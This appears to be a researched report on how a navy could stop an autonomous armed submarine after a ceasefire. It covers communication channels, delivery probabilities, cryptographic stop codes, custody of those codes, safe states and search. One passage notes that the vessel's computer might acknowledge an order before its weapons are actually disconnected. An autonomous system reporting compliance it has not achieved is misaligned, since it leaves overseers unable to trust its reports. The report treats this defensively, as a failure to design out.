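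Slower transmission can help a weak signal get through. In the method the Naval Submarine League describes, the station spreads each bit over many small pieces and the receiver averages them. Using 1,000 pieces per bit gives a gain of 30 decibels, but at 20,000 hertz this adds only about six metres of depth once the receiver's own noise sets the limit. If the station sent 50 pieces a second, the 500-bit order would take almost three hours, and the submarine would have to listen throughout.

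ELF would suit a stop order better than most messages, because the order can be very short. The U.S. Navy's *Extremely Low Frequency Transmitter Site, Clam Lake, Wisconsin* (2001) describes a slow but reliable one-way system that reached submarines hundreds of feet down, almost anywhere in the world, while they moved at normal speed. Space Academy calls such signals "bell-ringers", because they were mainly used to tell a crew to come up to VLF depth for the full message. A designer could make one code mean "cease attacks", so that an uncrewed submarine would not have to come up first.

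The difficult part is the transmitter on land. A wave at 76 hertz is about 4,000 kilometres long, so an efficient antenna would be impossibly large. The Clam Lake site had more than 28 miles of overhead line, but it and a second site in Michigan together radiated only eight watts. The navy built them on rock that conducts electricity poorly, which forced the current deep into the ground and made the antenna effectively larger. The submarine needs only a receiver, but according to Hydro International's *Technology in Focus*, the receiver uses a line antenna that trails behind the vessel. That may be awkward for a vessel as short as Excalibur.

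Sound travels much farther than radio under water, but at about 1,500 metres a second, a stop order takes 11 minutes to reach a submarine 1,000 kilometres away. A 40-knot torpedo covers more than seven nautical miles in that time, so the submarine could fire at a ship after the navy sent the order and hit it before the order arrived.

To send the order by sound, the navy also needs to know roughly where the submarine is. On day 30 it could be anywhere in a circle of about 1.6 million square nautical miles. A sound source with a range of 100 nautical miles covers about 31,000 square nautical miles, so the navy would need more than 50 sources, and more still because the areas they cover would have to overlap. If the submarine has stayed in a patrol area with a radius of 50 nautical miles, one source in the middle is enough.

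Sound hardly crosses from air into water, so a headquarters on land needs a ship, a seabed station or a relay vehicle that receives radio above the surface and sends sound below it. A relay already waiting at the edge of the patrol area could pass on the order within minutes of the ceasefire. Otherwise, it needs time to get there. But a relay that waits in one place for weeks reveals to an enemy roughly where to search.

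A satellite link can carry far more information than the other channels, including a report from the submarine. A stop order only requires the submarine to receive. It gives off no signal while receiving, so an enemy has to find the mast or buoy itself.

### Transmitters and relays in 2025 and 2026

VLF is the only long-range channel clearly in regular use. The contractor GovCIO provides engineering for the US Navy's Fixed Submarine Broadcast System at more than 12 sites in seven states and five allied countries (GovCIO, 2026). One American station, at Jim Creek in Washington state, has been on the air since 1953 and has a one-megawatt transmitter (Boone, *WWII Antenna Replaced*). The equipment is ageing, and in 2025 NAVWAR, the command that buys the US Navy's communications systems, asked companies to replace four types of transmitter that still ran on vacuum tubes.

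Large fixed antennas are easy targets in a war, so the United States also relays VLF messages from aircraft, under the name TACAMO. In December 2024 it chose Northrop Grumman to deliver the E-130J, a new aircraft for nuclear command and communications, I-Connect007 reported. The Naval Submarine League counted over two dozen VLF transmitters worldwide. A smaller navy may be able to buy an uncrewed submarine long before it has its own VLF station, and would then have to use an ally's or rely on another channel.

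The US Navy stopped operating its ELF system in September 2004, according to LaFrance (2005), in *U.S. Navy Extremely Low Frequency (ELF) Submarine Communications System*. The Physics Factbook quotes a 1999 source that gives 82 hertz for a Russian system, but that source is too old to show whether Russia still operates it. Older descriptions of ELF as the way to reach a deep submarine no longer hold for the United States, and a navy planning a long patrol should not assume it will have such a channel.

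Underwater networks are mostly at an earlier stage. In February 2026 DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the US Navy wanted to prototype one called NEREUS. The project would add routing to the fleet's existing acoustic equipment, which passes messages between two points, so that a message could travel through several. Shephard Media's *US Navy to develop an undersea networking capability to support UUV operations* describes NEREUS as a link between crewed submarines and uncrewed vehicles. Such a link would suit a stop order well, but the Navy's notice is for a prototype, and a working network on the high seas is still some way off.

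Other programmes also suggest that UNIDIR was right in 2015 to expect that communication would remain difficult for long missions in the near future. The AUKUS countries were looking for commercial technology to improve undersea command and communications in April 2025, according to Marine Technology News' *DoD Looks for Advance Underwater Communication Solutions* (2025). In October 2026 the manufacturer L3Harris publicised an acoustic communications system, Rock Lobster, in connection with the RIMPAC 2026 naval exercise.

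The US Navy tows a powerful low-frequency sonar called SURTASS LFA behind ships to find submarines at long range. A 2026 decision allows it 1,100 hours of transmission a year, according to Navy Region Hawaii. A navy might in principle send a coded signal from such a source, but the submarine would need to have left port with a decoder for that signal, so nobody could improvise this channel after the ceasefire.

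### The chance that the order arrives

With the invented case's 2% chance of a dead receiver and 80% chance of reception in each window, the chance that the order has still not arrived after n windows is:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.2ⁿ

| Windows since the ceasefire | Order not received, if the receiver works | Order not received, for any reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21.6% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.8% |
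| 5 | 0.03% | 2.03% |
| 7 | 0.001% | 2.001% |

The first few repetitions greatly improve the chance that the order arrives, but later ones add almost nothing. After one window, a dead receiver accounts for only about 9% of the cases in which the order has not arrived. That share rises to 72% after three windows and to nearly all cases after seven. The navy should keep sending anyway, since another broadcast takes little effort and the 2% chance of a dead receiver is only an estimate, but if six attempts have failed, it shouldn't expect the seventh to succeed.

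As with expiring permission, failure is more likely when missed windows come in runs. If one miss raises the chance of the next to 50%, a working receiver misses three in a row 5% of the time instead of 0.8%, and the overall chance of failure after three windows rises to 6.9%.

There are good physical reasons to expect such runs. Lightning is the main natural source of noise at these frequencies, and the Naval Submarine League notes that the noise is usually stronger at night and in summer. The signal can also fade when the boundary between day and night lies across its path, and a submarine that rises at the same hour every day may meet that boundary each time. The boundary's position is predictable, so planners can choose a better hour, or spread the windows over different hours so that they don't all fall at a bad one.

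Interference from the submarine's own generators, propeller shaft and other electrical equipment can also drown out the signal. A worn motor may therefore reduce reception for the rest of the patrol, even though the receiver still passes every test. The navy would have counted this receiver as working, but its chance of picking up the order in each window might be 30% instead of 80%. After three windows, 34% of orders would still be undelivered.

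### Why a second channel helps more than repetition

Suppose the designer adds a second receiver on a different channel, such as a satellite antenna, with the same 80% chance of receiving the order in each window and the same 2% chance of being dead. The weapon then misses the order only if both receivers miss it. If their failures are independent, this happens on about one patrol in 2,500 after seven windows, compared with one in 50 for the single receiver.

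The second channel doesn't have to be reliable. The "weak" channel in the next table has a 10% chance of failing completely, and if it does work, it gets the order through in only half of the windows.

| Equipment | Order not received after 3 windows | Order not received after 7 windows |
|---|---|---|
| One receiver | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| A weak second channel, independent of the first | 0.59% | 0.21% |
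| An equally good second channel, independent of the first | 0.08% | 0.04% |
| An equally good second channel, with a quarter of the 2% due to a shared fault | 0.55% | 0.52% |

For a navy with one receiver, waiting from the third window to the seventh cuts the risk from 2.8% to 2.0%, but the submarine might sink a frigate during those four days. Adding the weak channel instead cuts the risk to 0.59% without any extra waiting.

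In the last row, the total chance of a dead receiver is still assumed to be 2%, but 0.5 percentage points of it come from a fault that disables both receivers together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. This fault then makes up almost all of the remaining risk, and after seven windows the good second channel does worse than the weak one that has no shared fault.

Designers can easily build in faults that disable both channels. Both antennas may sit on one mast, or both receivers may take power from the same supply and pass messages to the same computer. A submarine whose clock is wrong may come up at the wrong time for both broadcasts. Both channels also fail if headquarters sends the order in a format that the software cannot read, or does not send it at all.

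Depth is a less obvious common cause of failure. VLF and satellite links both need an antenna at or near the surface, so a submarine that cannot rise, for example because a ballast pump has failed, may lose both at once while its torpedoes still work. A buoy that it can release from depth would help, and so would sound, which can reach the submarine where it is. An acoustic receiver is therefore probably the best one to pair with a VLF receiver, despite its much shorter range, provided the navy can get a sound source into the patrol area.

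Antennas and buoys fail in practice. PEO C4I, the US Navy office responsible for communications programmes, lists a "step change in buoy reliability" among the recent achievements of its undersea communications team, which suggests there was a good deal to improve. A navy that wants to use a figure like 2% should get it from trials of the whole receiving chain, in the water, for the full length of a patrol.

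A second channel also takes up space and energy, and gives an enemy another way to try to send false orders. It cannot help if the fault lies after the receivers, for example in the circuit that disconnects the weapons. Expiring permission works even with a dead receiver, but it needs that same circuit.

### What hiding is worth after a ceasefire

Every channel that works well near the surface makes the submarine easier to find. The U.S. Navy gave this as a main reason for building its extremely low frequency (ELF) radio system. Without ELF, a submarine could stay in continuous contact only by operating at or near the surface or floating an antenna there. To do this it had to go slowly, and aircraft or satellites might one day be able to detect its wake.

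The Defense Science Board's *Next-Generation Unmanned Undersea Systems* (2016) questioned whether uncrewed vehicles need to hide so carefully. The board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, thought the navy was designing them too much like crewed submarines. The navy can tolerate losing a vehicle that is cheap, has nobody on board and is one of many, so the vehicle can surface from time to time and use a radio or optical link. People then have more chance to supervise it, and it has to do less alone.

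This argument is strong for a survey vehicle and for most cheap craft, but weaker for a large submarine lying in ambush with torpedoes, which must stay hidden to do its job. In *Unmanned Mission Command, Pt. 2*, McGeehan, a US Navy officer, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same physics. He argues that commanders who cannot count on data links should state their intent clearly and give the machine wide latitude. That may work while the intent stays the same, but a ceasefire reverses it, and the more latitude the submarine has, the more harm it can do by acting on the old intent.

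Hiding becomes much less valuable on day 30. Before then, the navy might lose its submarine if it spent an hour at the surface. Afterwards, the other side has promised not to attack, while a missed order might restart the war. The navy would willingly give up some secrecy for a better chance of contact, but it can't tell the submarine this, because news of the ceasefire would have to arrive by the channel that isn't working.

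The designer therefore has to make this trade-off before launch, with a rule that also applies during war. The submarine could raise a satellite antenna whenever it has missed a set number of consecutive VLF windows. With a limit of two, a submarine with a working receiver would do this by chance about three times in a 90-day patrol, and with a limit of three, about once in every two patrols. That seems a small drawback, especially if the antenna only receives and stays up for a few minutes. If the VLF receiver had failed on day 21, the submarine would already be checking the satellite link every day by the time of the ceasefire.

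A navy may hesitate to order a submarine to surface fully and stay there, even when contact is good. The ceasefire may last only two weeks, and by then the other side would have had time to photograph the submarine, record its noise and work out where the navy tends to wait for ships. If the submarine is off the coast of a country that did not expect it, its appearance could endanger the ceasefire.

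The submarine could also be captured. McGeehan warns that a future autonomous system may hold a detailed model of how its commander thinks, and wants strong protection against attempts to extract it. The submarine could erase its memory before surfacing, but that would also erase the evidence of when it received the order and what it did next.

A navy can reduce some of these risks by choosing where the submarine surfaces. At 3 knots it travels 72 nautical miles a day, so two days after receiving the order it could surface 144 nautical miles from its patrol area, with its weapons disconnected for the whole journey. The other side would learn that the submarine exists, but not exactly where it had been waiting. But during those two days, the other side would have to rely on the navy's word that the submarine had obeyed the order.

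## Making sure the order is genuine and has been obeyed

When the submarine receives a stop order, it has to check that the order came from its own navy. The navy then has to find out whether the submarine obeyed. Both tasks are harder than with a crewed ship, because nobody on board can query a strange message or report what happened next.

### Forged orders and rejected orders

A weapon can make two errors with an order: it can obey a forged one or reject a real one.

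| Order | If the submarine obeys a forgery | If the submarine rejects the real order |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The navy loses the use of an armed submarine, perhaps in the middle of a war | The submarine may sink a ship during a ceasefire |
| Resume attacks | The submarine may sink a ship during a ceasefire | The submarine stays disarmed until a later order gets through |

Both errors that could break a ceasefire leave the submarine armed when it should not be, so the designer should make the submarine accept a stop order more readily than an order to resume. One valid code on any channel could be enough to stop it, while resuming could require codes from two officers and a second message in the next listening window.

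However, a weapon shouldn't accept a stop order too easily, because an enemy could forge one. According to Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, the US Strategic Air Command refused to fit its operational missiles with the remote self-destruct mechanism that test missiles carried, because it feared that the Soviet Union might learn to trigger it. This is less of a concern for a submarine whose permission to fire expires unless renewed, since an enemy can already disarm it by blocking three daily renewals. A forged stop order achieves little more if the submarine only disconnects its weapons and stays submerged. If the order also brings the submarine to the surface, the enemy learns where it is, so surfacing should require stronger proof that the order is genuine than ceasing fire does.

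Recorded messages are another reason to treat the two orders differently. An enemy who records a real stop order and repeats it during the ceasefire only helps the navy. But suppose the ceasefire lapses and the navy sends an order to resume on day 40, which the submarine misses. On day 41 the governments renew the ceasefire, and on day 42 someone broadcasts a recording of the order to resume. The order is genuine, so the submarine would obey it unless the order carried an expiry date.

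### Checking an order without being able to issue one

The navy digitally signs each order with a private key that it keeps ashore, and the submarine checks the signature with a related public key, which cannot create signatures. According to a notice of new American cryptographic standards in the Federal Register (2024), signatures detect unauthorized changes to a message and authenticate the signer. If someone changes "stop" to "resume", the check fails.

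A one-time code is simpler and much shorter:

1. Before launch, the navy picks a long random number and keeps it ashore.
2. It puts the number through a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but that nobody can practically reverse, and stores the result in the submarine.
3. To stop the submarine, the navy broadcasts the number.
4. The submarine applies the same function to the number it receives. If the result matches the stored one, it obeys.

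Leslie Lamport's *Password Authentication with Insecure Communication* (1981) applies this idea to logging in to distant computers. Lamport says his method stays secure even if an intruder reads the computer's stored data and listens to the connection. It hashes one secret repeatedly to produce a series of codes, then uses them in reverse order, so that hashing each new code gives the previous one. This would suit the daily renewals of an expiring permission. A submarine that has missed three renewals can hash the fourth four times to get back to the last code it accepted.

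With either method, an enemy who captures the submarine and reads its memory does not learn how to issue orders. The navy should still give every submarine different codes, because using a one-time code reveals it. Hashing protects only long codes. A captor with an ordinary computer can hash all four billion 32-bit codes in minutes, but no computer can try every 128-bit code.

### What three letters can prove

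A long code takes a long time to send on a slow channel. On the extremely low frequency (ELF) system that the US Navy closed in 2004, a message to a deep submarine was only three letters long. Arms Control Wonk (2006) reports that the crew looked up the letters in an inch-thick book kept in a safe. Altgelt's *The World's Largest "Radio" Station* reports that a Navy spokesman compared this with the days when fleets fought whole wars using two- and three-letter flag signals.

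A three-letter code can convey many different orders, but it is weak proof that an order is genuine, because there are only 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 combinations. If the submarine accepts n attempts and there are N possible codes, an enemy's chance of guessing the right one is n/N. One guess in each daily window gives a chance of 0.5% over a 90-day patrol, and 100 guesses in each window raise it to 51%. The risk is also higher if many codes have a meaning. With 1,000 meanings in the codebook, a random group of three letters has a 6% chance of being a valid message. An enemy would need a suitable transmitter, which is a real obstacle at ELF, but a navy should not rely on that alone.

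The next table compares how long each kind of proof takes to send. It assumes one bit a minute for ELF radio, the rate given in Bellovin's *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004), and 50 bits a second for very low frequency (VLF) radio. The signature is the shortest version of ML-DSA, one of the new American standards, and is 2,420 bytes long according to Project Eleven's *ML-DSA*.

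| Proof | Length | Time at ELF | Time at VLF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three letters | About 14 bits | 14 minutes | Less than a second |
| Short random code | 32 bits | 32 minutes | Less than a second |
| Long one-time code | 128 bits | Just over two hours | 2.6 seconds |
| ML-DSA signature | 19,360 bits | More than 13 days | 6.5 minutes |

A navy with both channels could use three letters to mean "hold fire and come up for a full message", then send the full order by VLF with a long code. If an enemy guessed the three-letter code, the submarine would lose a few hours of its patrol and come closer to the surface for a while.

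### Locks on nuclear weapons

Armed forces have worked on this problem longest with nuclear weapons. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* states that an American nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the President authorizes it and never detonate otherwise. The Nautilus Institute's *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* explains that these demands conflict, because keeping a weapon always ready makes it more likely to go off by mistake, while adding many safeguards makes it more likely to fail when a government needs it.

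In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks, called permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces. They keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The locks addressed a danger American officials saw in Germany and Turkey, where foreign pilots sat in bombers loaded with working nuclear weapons. The only sign of American control was one young sentry with a carbine, according to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*.

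Bellovin writes that the American military strongly opposed the locks at first, partly because it resented the distrust and partly because it feared the locks would make the weapons less reliable. The generals accepted the locks when they saw that they could place locked weapons near the front with less risk of the Soviet army capturing and using them. Similarly, a navy that trusts its stop orders may send more armed submarines to more dangerous places.

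Designers of nuclear locks also had to protect the codes from their own side. A technician who unlocks one bomb to change its battery must not learn the code for all the others. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes the solution, a one-way calculation that derives a single weapon's code from a master code and cannot be reversed. The navy could derive its submarines' stop codes in the same way.

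Another feature of the locks would be dangerous to copy directly. A locked nuclear weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong codes. If too many wrong codes instead made the submarine ignore all further messages, anyone who wanted the ceasefire to fail could block the real stop order by sending wrong codes first. Too many wrong codes should either disarm the submarine or have no effect.

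A good lock can fail through careless use. By one account, Strategic Air Command kept the launch code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that this account confuses the locks with a different control system. Even so, a code that everybody knows gives no protection in either system.

The closest precedent for a stop order is a proposal that was never adopted. In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, Frankel (1990) proposed giving each missile a random 32-bit destruct code and allowing only a few tries. Frankel noted that the United States and the Soviet Union had each promised in 1971 to "immediately make every effort" to render harmless or destroy a nuclear weapon launched by mistake, but that the United States had never fielded a way to do so in flight.

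To reassure governments that feared a code might be stolen, he added a "disable code" that would permanently turn off the destruct mechanism once a country had irrevocably decided to fight. Using such a code on the submarine would be a mistake, because the navy would need the mechanism again at the next ceasefire.

### Where the comparison fails

A nuclear lock keeps the weapon safe when no message arrives, but the submarine leaves port already armed, so it stays dangerous if no stop order reaches it. An expiring permission is closer to a nuclear lock than a stop order is, because each renewal unlocks the weapon for only a few more days.

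The safety of nuclear weapons has also depended on the people operating them. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. The captain believed war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Three officers had to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. The invented submarine has nobody like Arkhipov aboard, and a designer cannot easily write doubts like his into software.

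The Department of Defense requires at least two qualified people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon. An autonomous submarine has no one aboard to guard it, so a foreign navy that found it could take it apart undisturbed. This makes it especially important that the vessel carry nothing that could be used to issue orders.

Nuclear practice gives no usable figure for how reliably a stop order works. The United States limits the chance of a premature detonation in normal conditions to one in a billion over a weapon's life, but that limit applies to accidents before the weapon receives its arming signals. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* states that the overall probability that nuclear commands take effect is unknown and that the performance data remain secret.

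A wrongful stop is also usually less serious for a submarine than for a nuclear missile. A government that doubted whether its nuclear missiles would work might lose its deterrent, while a navy can usually cope with a disarmed submarine. The submarine's designer can therefore give more weight to "never" than to "always".

### Who holds the codes if a government falls

Someone with no right to give an order can still send it with a valid code. According to War on the Rocks, in the American system an officer reads out a sequence of letters and the president answers from a laminated card. If the codes match, the officer takes this as proof that the order comes from the president or a lawful successor. A general who had seized the right card in a coup could pass the same check. This matters a great deal for an order to resume attacks, but much less for an order to stop, which is welcome during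 a ceasefire whoever sends it.

A war may also kill the people who hold the codes. A Cold War study from the National Academies Press estimated that the United States or the Soviet Union could disable the other's command system with 1 to 5 percent of its nuclear arsenal, although many of the other side's weapons would survive. A submarine whose permission expires unless renewed would disarm itself after such an attack, provided that no computer kept renewing the permission automatically.

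If the government surrenders, the victor will want the codes. The navy should have separate codes for stopping and resuming, so that it can hand over the stop codes and destroy the resume codes. Otherwise the victor would gain a working weapon it could use against another country.

When a country splits, several governments may claim the same submarine. *Defense*, an article in the magazine Reason, reports that when the Soviet Union broke up, aides to Boris Yeltsin spoke of launch keys that required the central government and four republics to act together. This second-hand account is weak evidence of how the system worked. But such an arrangement would work badly for stop orders, because any one of the five governments could prevent the weapon from stopping.

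Secret sharing lets a navy choose how many people must agree to recover a code. In the simplest version, the navy marks the code as a point on an axis, draws a random line through it, and gives each person a different point on the line. Any two people can redraw the line and find the code, but one person alone learns nothing about it.

Suppose five people hold shares of the stop code. Each has a 90% chance of being reachable on day 30 and a 1% chance of having leaked their share, independently of the others. If all five shares are needed, the navy has only a 59% chance of being able to send the order. If any one share is enough, there is a 4.9% chance that the code has leaked. If any two are enough, the navy fails to assemble the code in about one case in 2,000, and an enemy could assemble it in about one in 1,000.

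| Arrangement | How it works | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escrow | A neutral state or organization holds the stop code and releases it on an agreed event | The code survives the fall of the owner's government | Spies or political pressure may get the code out early, and the parties may dispute whether the event has happened |
| Shared custody | Several holders each have a share, and a set number must combine them | No single death or theft is decisive | One attack may kill several holders, or rival governments may each hold too few shares |
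| Handover under an armistice | The owner gives the stop code to the other side or to a commission | Nobody outside the navy holds the code during the war | A collapsed government may have nobody to hand it over, and the code may be false |

For the hypothetical submarine, it seems best to split the code into five shares, any two of which can rebuild it, and to keep one share in a neutral country. The neutral holder could not stop the submarine alone but could do so with a surviving officer who holds another share. Whoever assembles the code also needs a transmitter, so a neutral country without a VLF station would have to arrange in advance to use one.

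Handing the enemy a submarine's stop code works better when the war is truly over. During a two-week truce, it would let the enemy disarm the submarine on the day fighting resumed. The owner can make a false code easier to detect by depositing the hash of the real one with a neutral body before launch. An inspector would also have to confirm before launch that the submarine contained the same hash. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) proposes a similar system for records of attacks. A treaty organization would hold only the records' hashes and time stamps, so that it could detect later changes without seeing the contents.

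### Where the weapon should go when it stops

After accepting the order, the submarine enters its safe state. Every choice leaves some danger behind.

| Safe state | Danger to shipping | Danger to recovery crews | Danger to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disarm and surface | Ships may collide with it, especially at night | Live explosives on board, though crews can see and reach the vessel | Anyone nearby can photograph or seize it |
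| Return home | Collision during a long trip | Lowest, if specialists meet it in a prepared place | Someone may follow it to its base |
| Settle on the seabed | Little for most ships, but trawl nets may catch it in shallow water | Divers or robots must work beside live explosives under water | A rival may find and raise it |
| Sink | Similar to settling, but permanent | The hull may break up and scatter its weapons | Salvagers may recover equipment from the wreck |
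| Self-destruct | The explosion may damage a passing ship | Part of the charge may remain live | Lowest, if the charge destroys everything sensitive |

Returning home takes too long. At 3 knots, a submarine 3,000 nautical miles from port would need about 42 days, and the other side could not see it during the trip. Settling on the seabed is impossible over much of the high seas because the water is deeper than the hull can withstand. In shallow water it would save energy, but the navy might lose the vessel if its battery ran down before a recovery ship came.

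Frankel suggested that a stop order to a cruise missile could disarm the warhead, turn the missile towards an uninhabited place, make it climb to where others could see it, and switch on a beacon. A similar sequence suits the hypothetical submarine, which would disconnect its weapons, leave the patrol area, then surface with lights and a radio beacon. Surfacing gives up some secrecy, but it lets the other side check that the submarine has obeyed and lets ships avoid it. If the submarine is too damaged to surface safely, the next best choice is to settle or sink in a place that its owner can announce. Self-destruction should be a last resort during a ceasefire, because an explosion could be mistaken for an attack.

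Nuclear weapon designers prioritize destroying the codes if an enemy may capture the weapon. A submarine that stores only hashes and public keys for checking orders has much less to erase before it surfaces. It can keep its log, which may be the best evidence of when it stopped.

### What a missing acknowledgement means

In the invented case, a submarine that receives the stop order sends one short acknowledgement, which has a 90% chance of reaching the navy. We assume for now that the submarine has obeyed unless its receiver is dead. Before listening for a reply, the navy would put the chance that the submarine is still active at 2%.

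Imagine 1,000 such submarines. Twenty have dead receivers, so they remain active and send nothing. The other 980 obey and reply, but the navy fails to hear 98 of them. It therefore hears nothing from 118 submarines, of which 20 are active. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

P(active | no reply) = (0.02 × 1) / (0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.02 / 0.118 ≈ 17%

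After one missing reply, the submarine is more than eight times as likely to still be active, but it has probably obeyed the order. The navy would be wrong to announce either that the submarine has stopped or that it is out of control.

The 17% figure assumes that a working receiver has already picked up the order, which is reasonable after a week of repeated broadcasts. On the evening of day 30, after a single window, there is a 21.6% chance that the order has not arrived. If the submarine has not replied by then, the chance that it is still active is about 73%, falling to about 22% if it has still not replied after three windows. These figures do not account for an expiring permission, which could disarm the submarine even if its receiver had failed.

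Missing replies are weaker evidence of disobedience if a single fault could have stopped them all. If an obedient submarine replies three times and each reply has an independent 90% chance of arriving, three missing replies raise the probability that the submarine has disobeyed from 2% to 95%. If half of the 10% loss comes from a broken transmitter, which would stop all three replies, the probability rises only to 29%, and further silence hardly changes it. The submarine may also have sunk before day 30, in which case it is silent and harmless. Silence cannot prove obedience because obedient, disobedient and sunken submarines can all be silent.

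### What would settle the matter

A reply is much better evidence than silence, but it can still mislead. The submarine's computer might acknowledge the order before the circuit that disconnects the weapons has worked. The reply should therefore include a measurement from the weapons' side of that circuit, showing that no power can reach them. The submarine also needs a secret key to sign its reply. A captor might extract this key and use it to send the navy a false assurance, but could not use it to forge an order.

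The other government has less reason to believe a reply relayed by the navy. *Nuclear Command and Control* describes a similar problem of distrust with sensors that monitor nuclear tests. The sensor created its signing key inside a package that both sides had already sealed, so that neither could later dismiss a signature as forged. Governments could agree before a war to put such a device on an armed submarine, but they would probably be unwilling.

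The device could also give away the submarine's position. Under President Carter, the United States proposed moving 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, with a Soviet sensor in each silo to report only whether the silo held a missile. Cryptographers found that the random numbers in some digital signatures could hide an extra ten bits, enough to identify the silo. Ten hidden bits could also narrow the position of a submarine in a patrol area with a radius of 50 nautical miles to about 8 square nautical miles. A signature method without random numbers would close this channel.

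Physical evidence would settle whether the submarine has obeyed, and the strongest comes from inspecting it after it surfaces. Specialists confirm its identity, count its weapons against the loading record, and check that the firing circuits are disconnected. If it left port with four torpedoes, they need to find all four or establish what happened to any that are missing. Its log can then show when it received the order and whether it disarmed before or after any disputed attack.

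A wreck is nearly as good evidence if investigators can identify it and account for every weapon, including any mines it laid earlier. A photograph of a similar vessel at the surface is weaker evidence because it does not show the state of the circuits. The sound of an underwater explosion is weaker still. Frankel worried that a country could stage an explosion while its warhead flew on, and a navy could set off a charge in the patrol area and claim that its submarine had been destroyed.

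## What to do when the weapon does not answer

By the end of day 32, the navy in the invented case has sent its stop order in three listening windows and received no reply. Unless the submarine has an expiring permission, there is still about a 22% chance that it is active. The navy cannot honestly tell the other government that the danger is over, but sending warships to sink a submarine that has probably obeyed would be rash. The navy should begin with steps that do little harm if the submarine turns out to be safe.

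| Step | When to begin | When to go further |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the order on every channel | The first window closes without a valid reply | Immediately, without waiting to see whether repetition works |
| Warn the former enemy and shipping | The same evening | The navy can describe an area that ships are able to avoid |
| Keep vessels out of that area | The warning has reached governments and shipowners | The submarine stays silent |
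| Wait for built-in limits | A limit is due within days | The date passes and the remaining risk is still too high, or the next limit is weeks away |
| Search | The submarine may still be armed, and the available ships can cover the likely area in a few days | Searchers find the submarine and identify it |
| Disable or destroy it | A stop order at close range has failed, ships cannot simply avoid the submarine, and the other government has agreed | The submarine can no longer move or fire |
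| Recover it and make the warheads safe | The submarine is stationary and its timers have run out, or specialists can check the firing circuits from a distance | Specialists have accounted for every weapon |

The navy continues the early steps while it takes the later ones. For example, it keeps broadcasting during the search, and it keeps the warning in force until it has recovered the submarine or has good evidence that the weapons are harmless.

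### Repeating the order and keeping ships away

After one window without a reply, the chance that the submarine is still active is about 73%. A navy that waited a week before warning anyone would therefore leave the enemy crews uninformed when they were in most danger, and would probably be neglecting a legal duty to warn.

The navy should also broadcast outside the scheduled windows, because a submarine with a faulty clock comes up to listen at the wrong hour. The ship or relay vehicle that will send the order by sound should leave port on day 30, since it may take days to arrive.

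A warning is useful only if ships can act on it. Suppose the patrol area is a circle with a radius of 50 nautical miles, the submarine's navigation error has grown by one mile a day since day 20, and its torpedoes can run ten miles. On day 30, ships should stay at least 70 miles from the centre. A ship whose course runs straight through the middle would have to travel at most 80 extra miles, which takes a little over five hours at 15 knots. By day 50 the radius to avoid would be 90 miles. Ships could still go around that on the open ocean, but it might close a strait.

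The other government may suspect a trick, because a navy could claim to have lost a submarine to keep rivals out of useful waters. The owner can make the warning more credible by naming a limited area, giving a date for the next update and inviting observers to join the search. It should also issue a milder notice for the surrounding ocean, asking crews to report anything unusual, in case the submarine has strayed outside its area.

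Whether to search depends largely on the limits the designer built in. If the submarine's permission expires after three missed windows, it should have disarmed by day 32. If that mechanism fails one time in 100, independently of the receiver, the chance that the submarine is still active falls from 22% to about 0.2%. The navy could then reasonably keep the warning and skip the search. If the only limit is a 90-day clock, waiting for it to run out means another 58 days with a roughly one in five chance that the submarine is still armed.

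### How large the search could become

After ten days at 3 knots, the submarine could be up to 720 nautical miles from its last known position, which gives a search area of about 1.6 million square nautical miles. By day 30, the radius is three times as large and the area nine times as large.

| Day | Farthest possible distance from the last position | Area of that circle | Area if the submarine has kept to its patrol, with navigation error |
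|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 720 nautical miles | 1.6 million square nautical miles | 11,000 square nautical miles |
| 50 | 2,160 nautical miles | 14.7 million square nautical miles | 20,000 square nautical miles |

The largest of these areas covers about a seventh of the world's ocean. Coastlines would reduce it somewhat, but the mission boundary would reduce it far more. If the navy can trust that the submarine stayed inside that boundary, the search area on day 30 is less than a hundredth of the full circle.

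Suppose each searching ship travels at 10 knots and detects the submarine anywhere within a mile on either side. Each ship then covers 480 square miles a day. The full circle grows by about 342,000 square miles between day 30 and day 31, so it would take more than 700 ships just to keep up with its growth. Ten ships could cover the smaller area in less than two and a half days.

A single pass could miss the submarine, because it can move into water that the ships have already searched. If its movements are effectively random relative to theirs, the chance of finding it is 1 − e^(−c), where c is the area searched divided by the total area. Covering the area once gives a 63% chance. Covering it three times raises that to 95% and would take ten ships about a week. If they still find nothing, the submarine is probably outside the area, on the seabed or quieter than the navy assumed.

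### Why the owner cannot easily find its own submarine

The navy knows what its submarine sounds like, but had it designed to be as quiet as possible. Sparrow and Lucas point out that an uncrewed submarine can be smaller, and therefore quieter, than a crewed one doing similar work. If the uncrewed submarine switches off its motor and drifts, it is even quieter. Searchers can send out pulses of sound and listen for echoes, but a small hull returns a weak echo that they may confuse with one from a whale or a rock.

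Even partial concealment makes a search much slower. Late in the Second World War, Germany fitted most of its submarines with snorkels, tubes that let them run diesel engines while submerged. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Last Battle of the Atlantic*, the snorkels made the boats much harder for Allied aircraft to find, so the Allies again had to rely on painstaking searches by surface ships.

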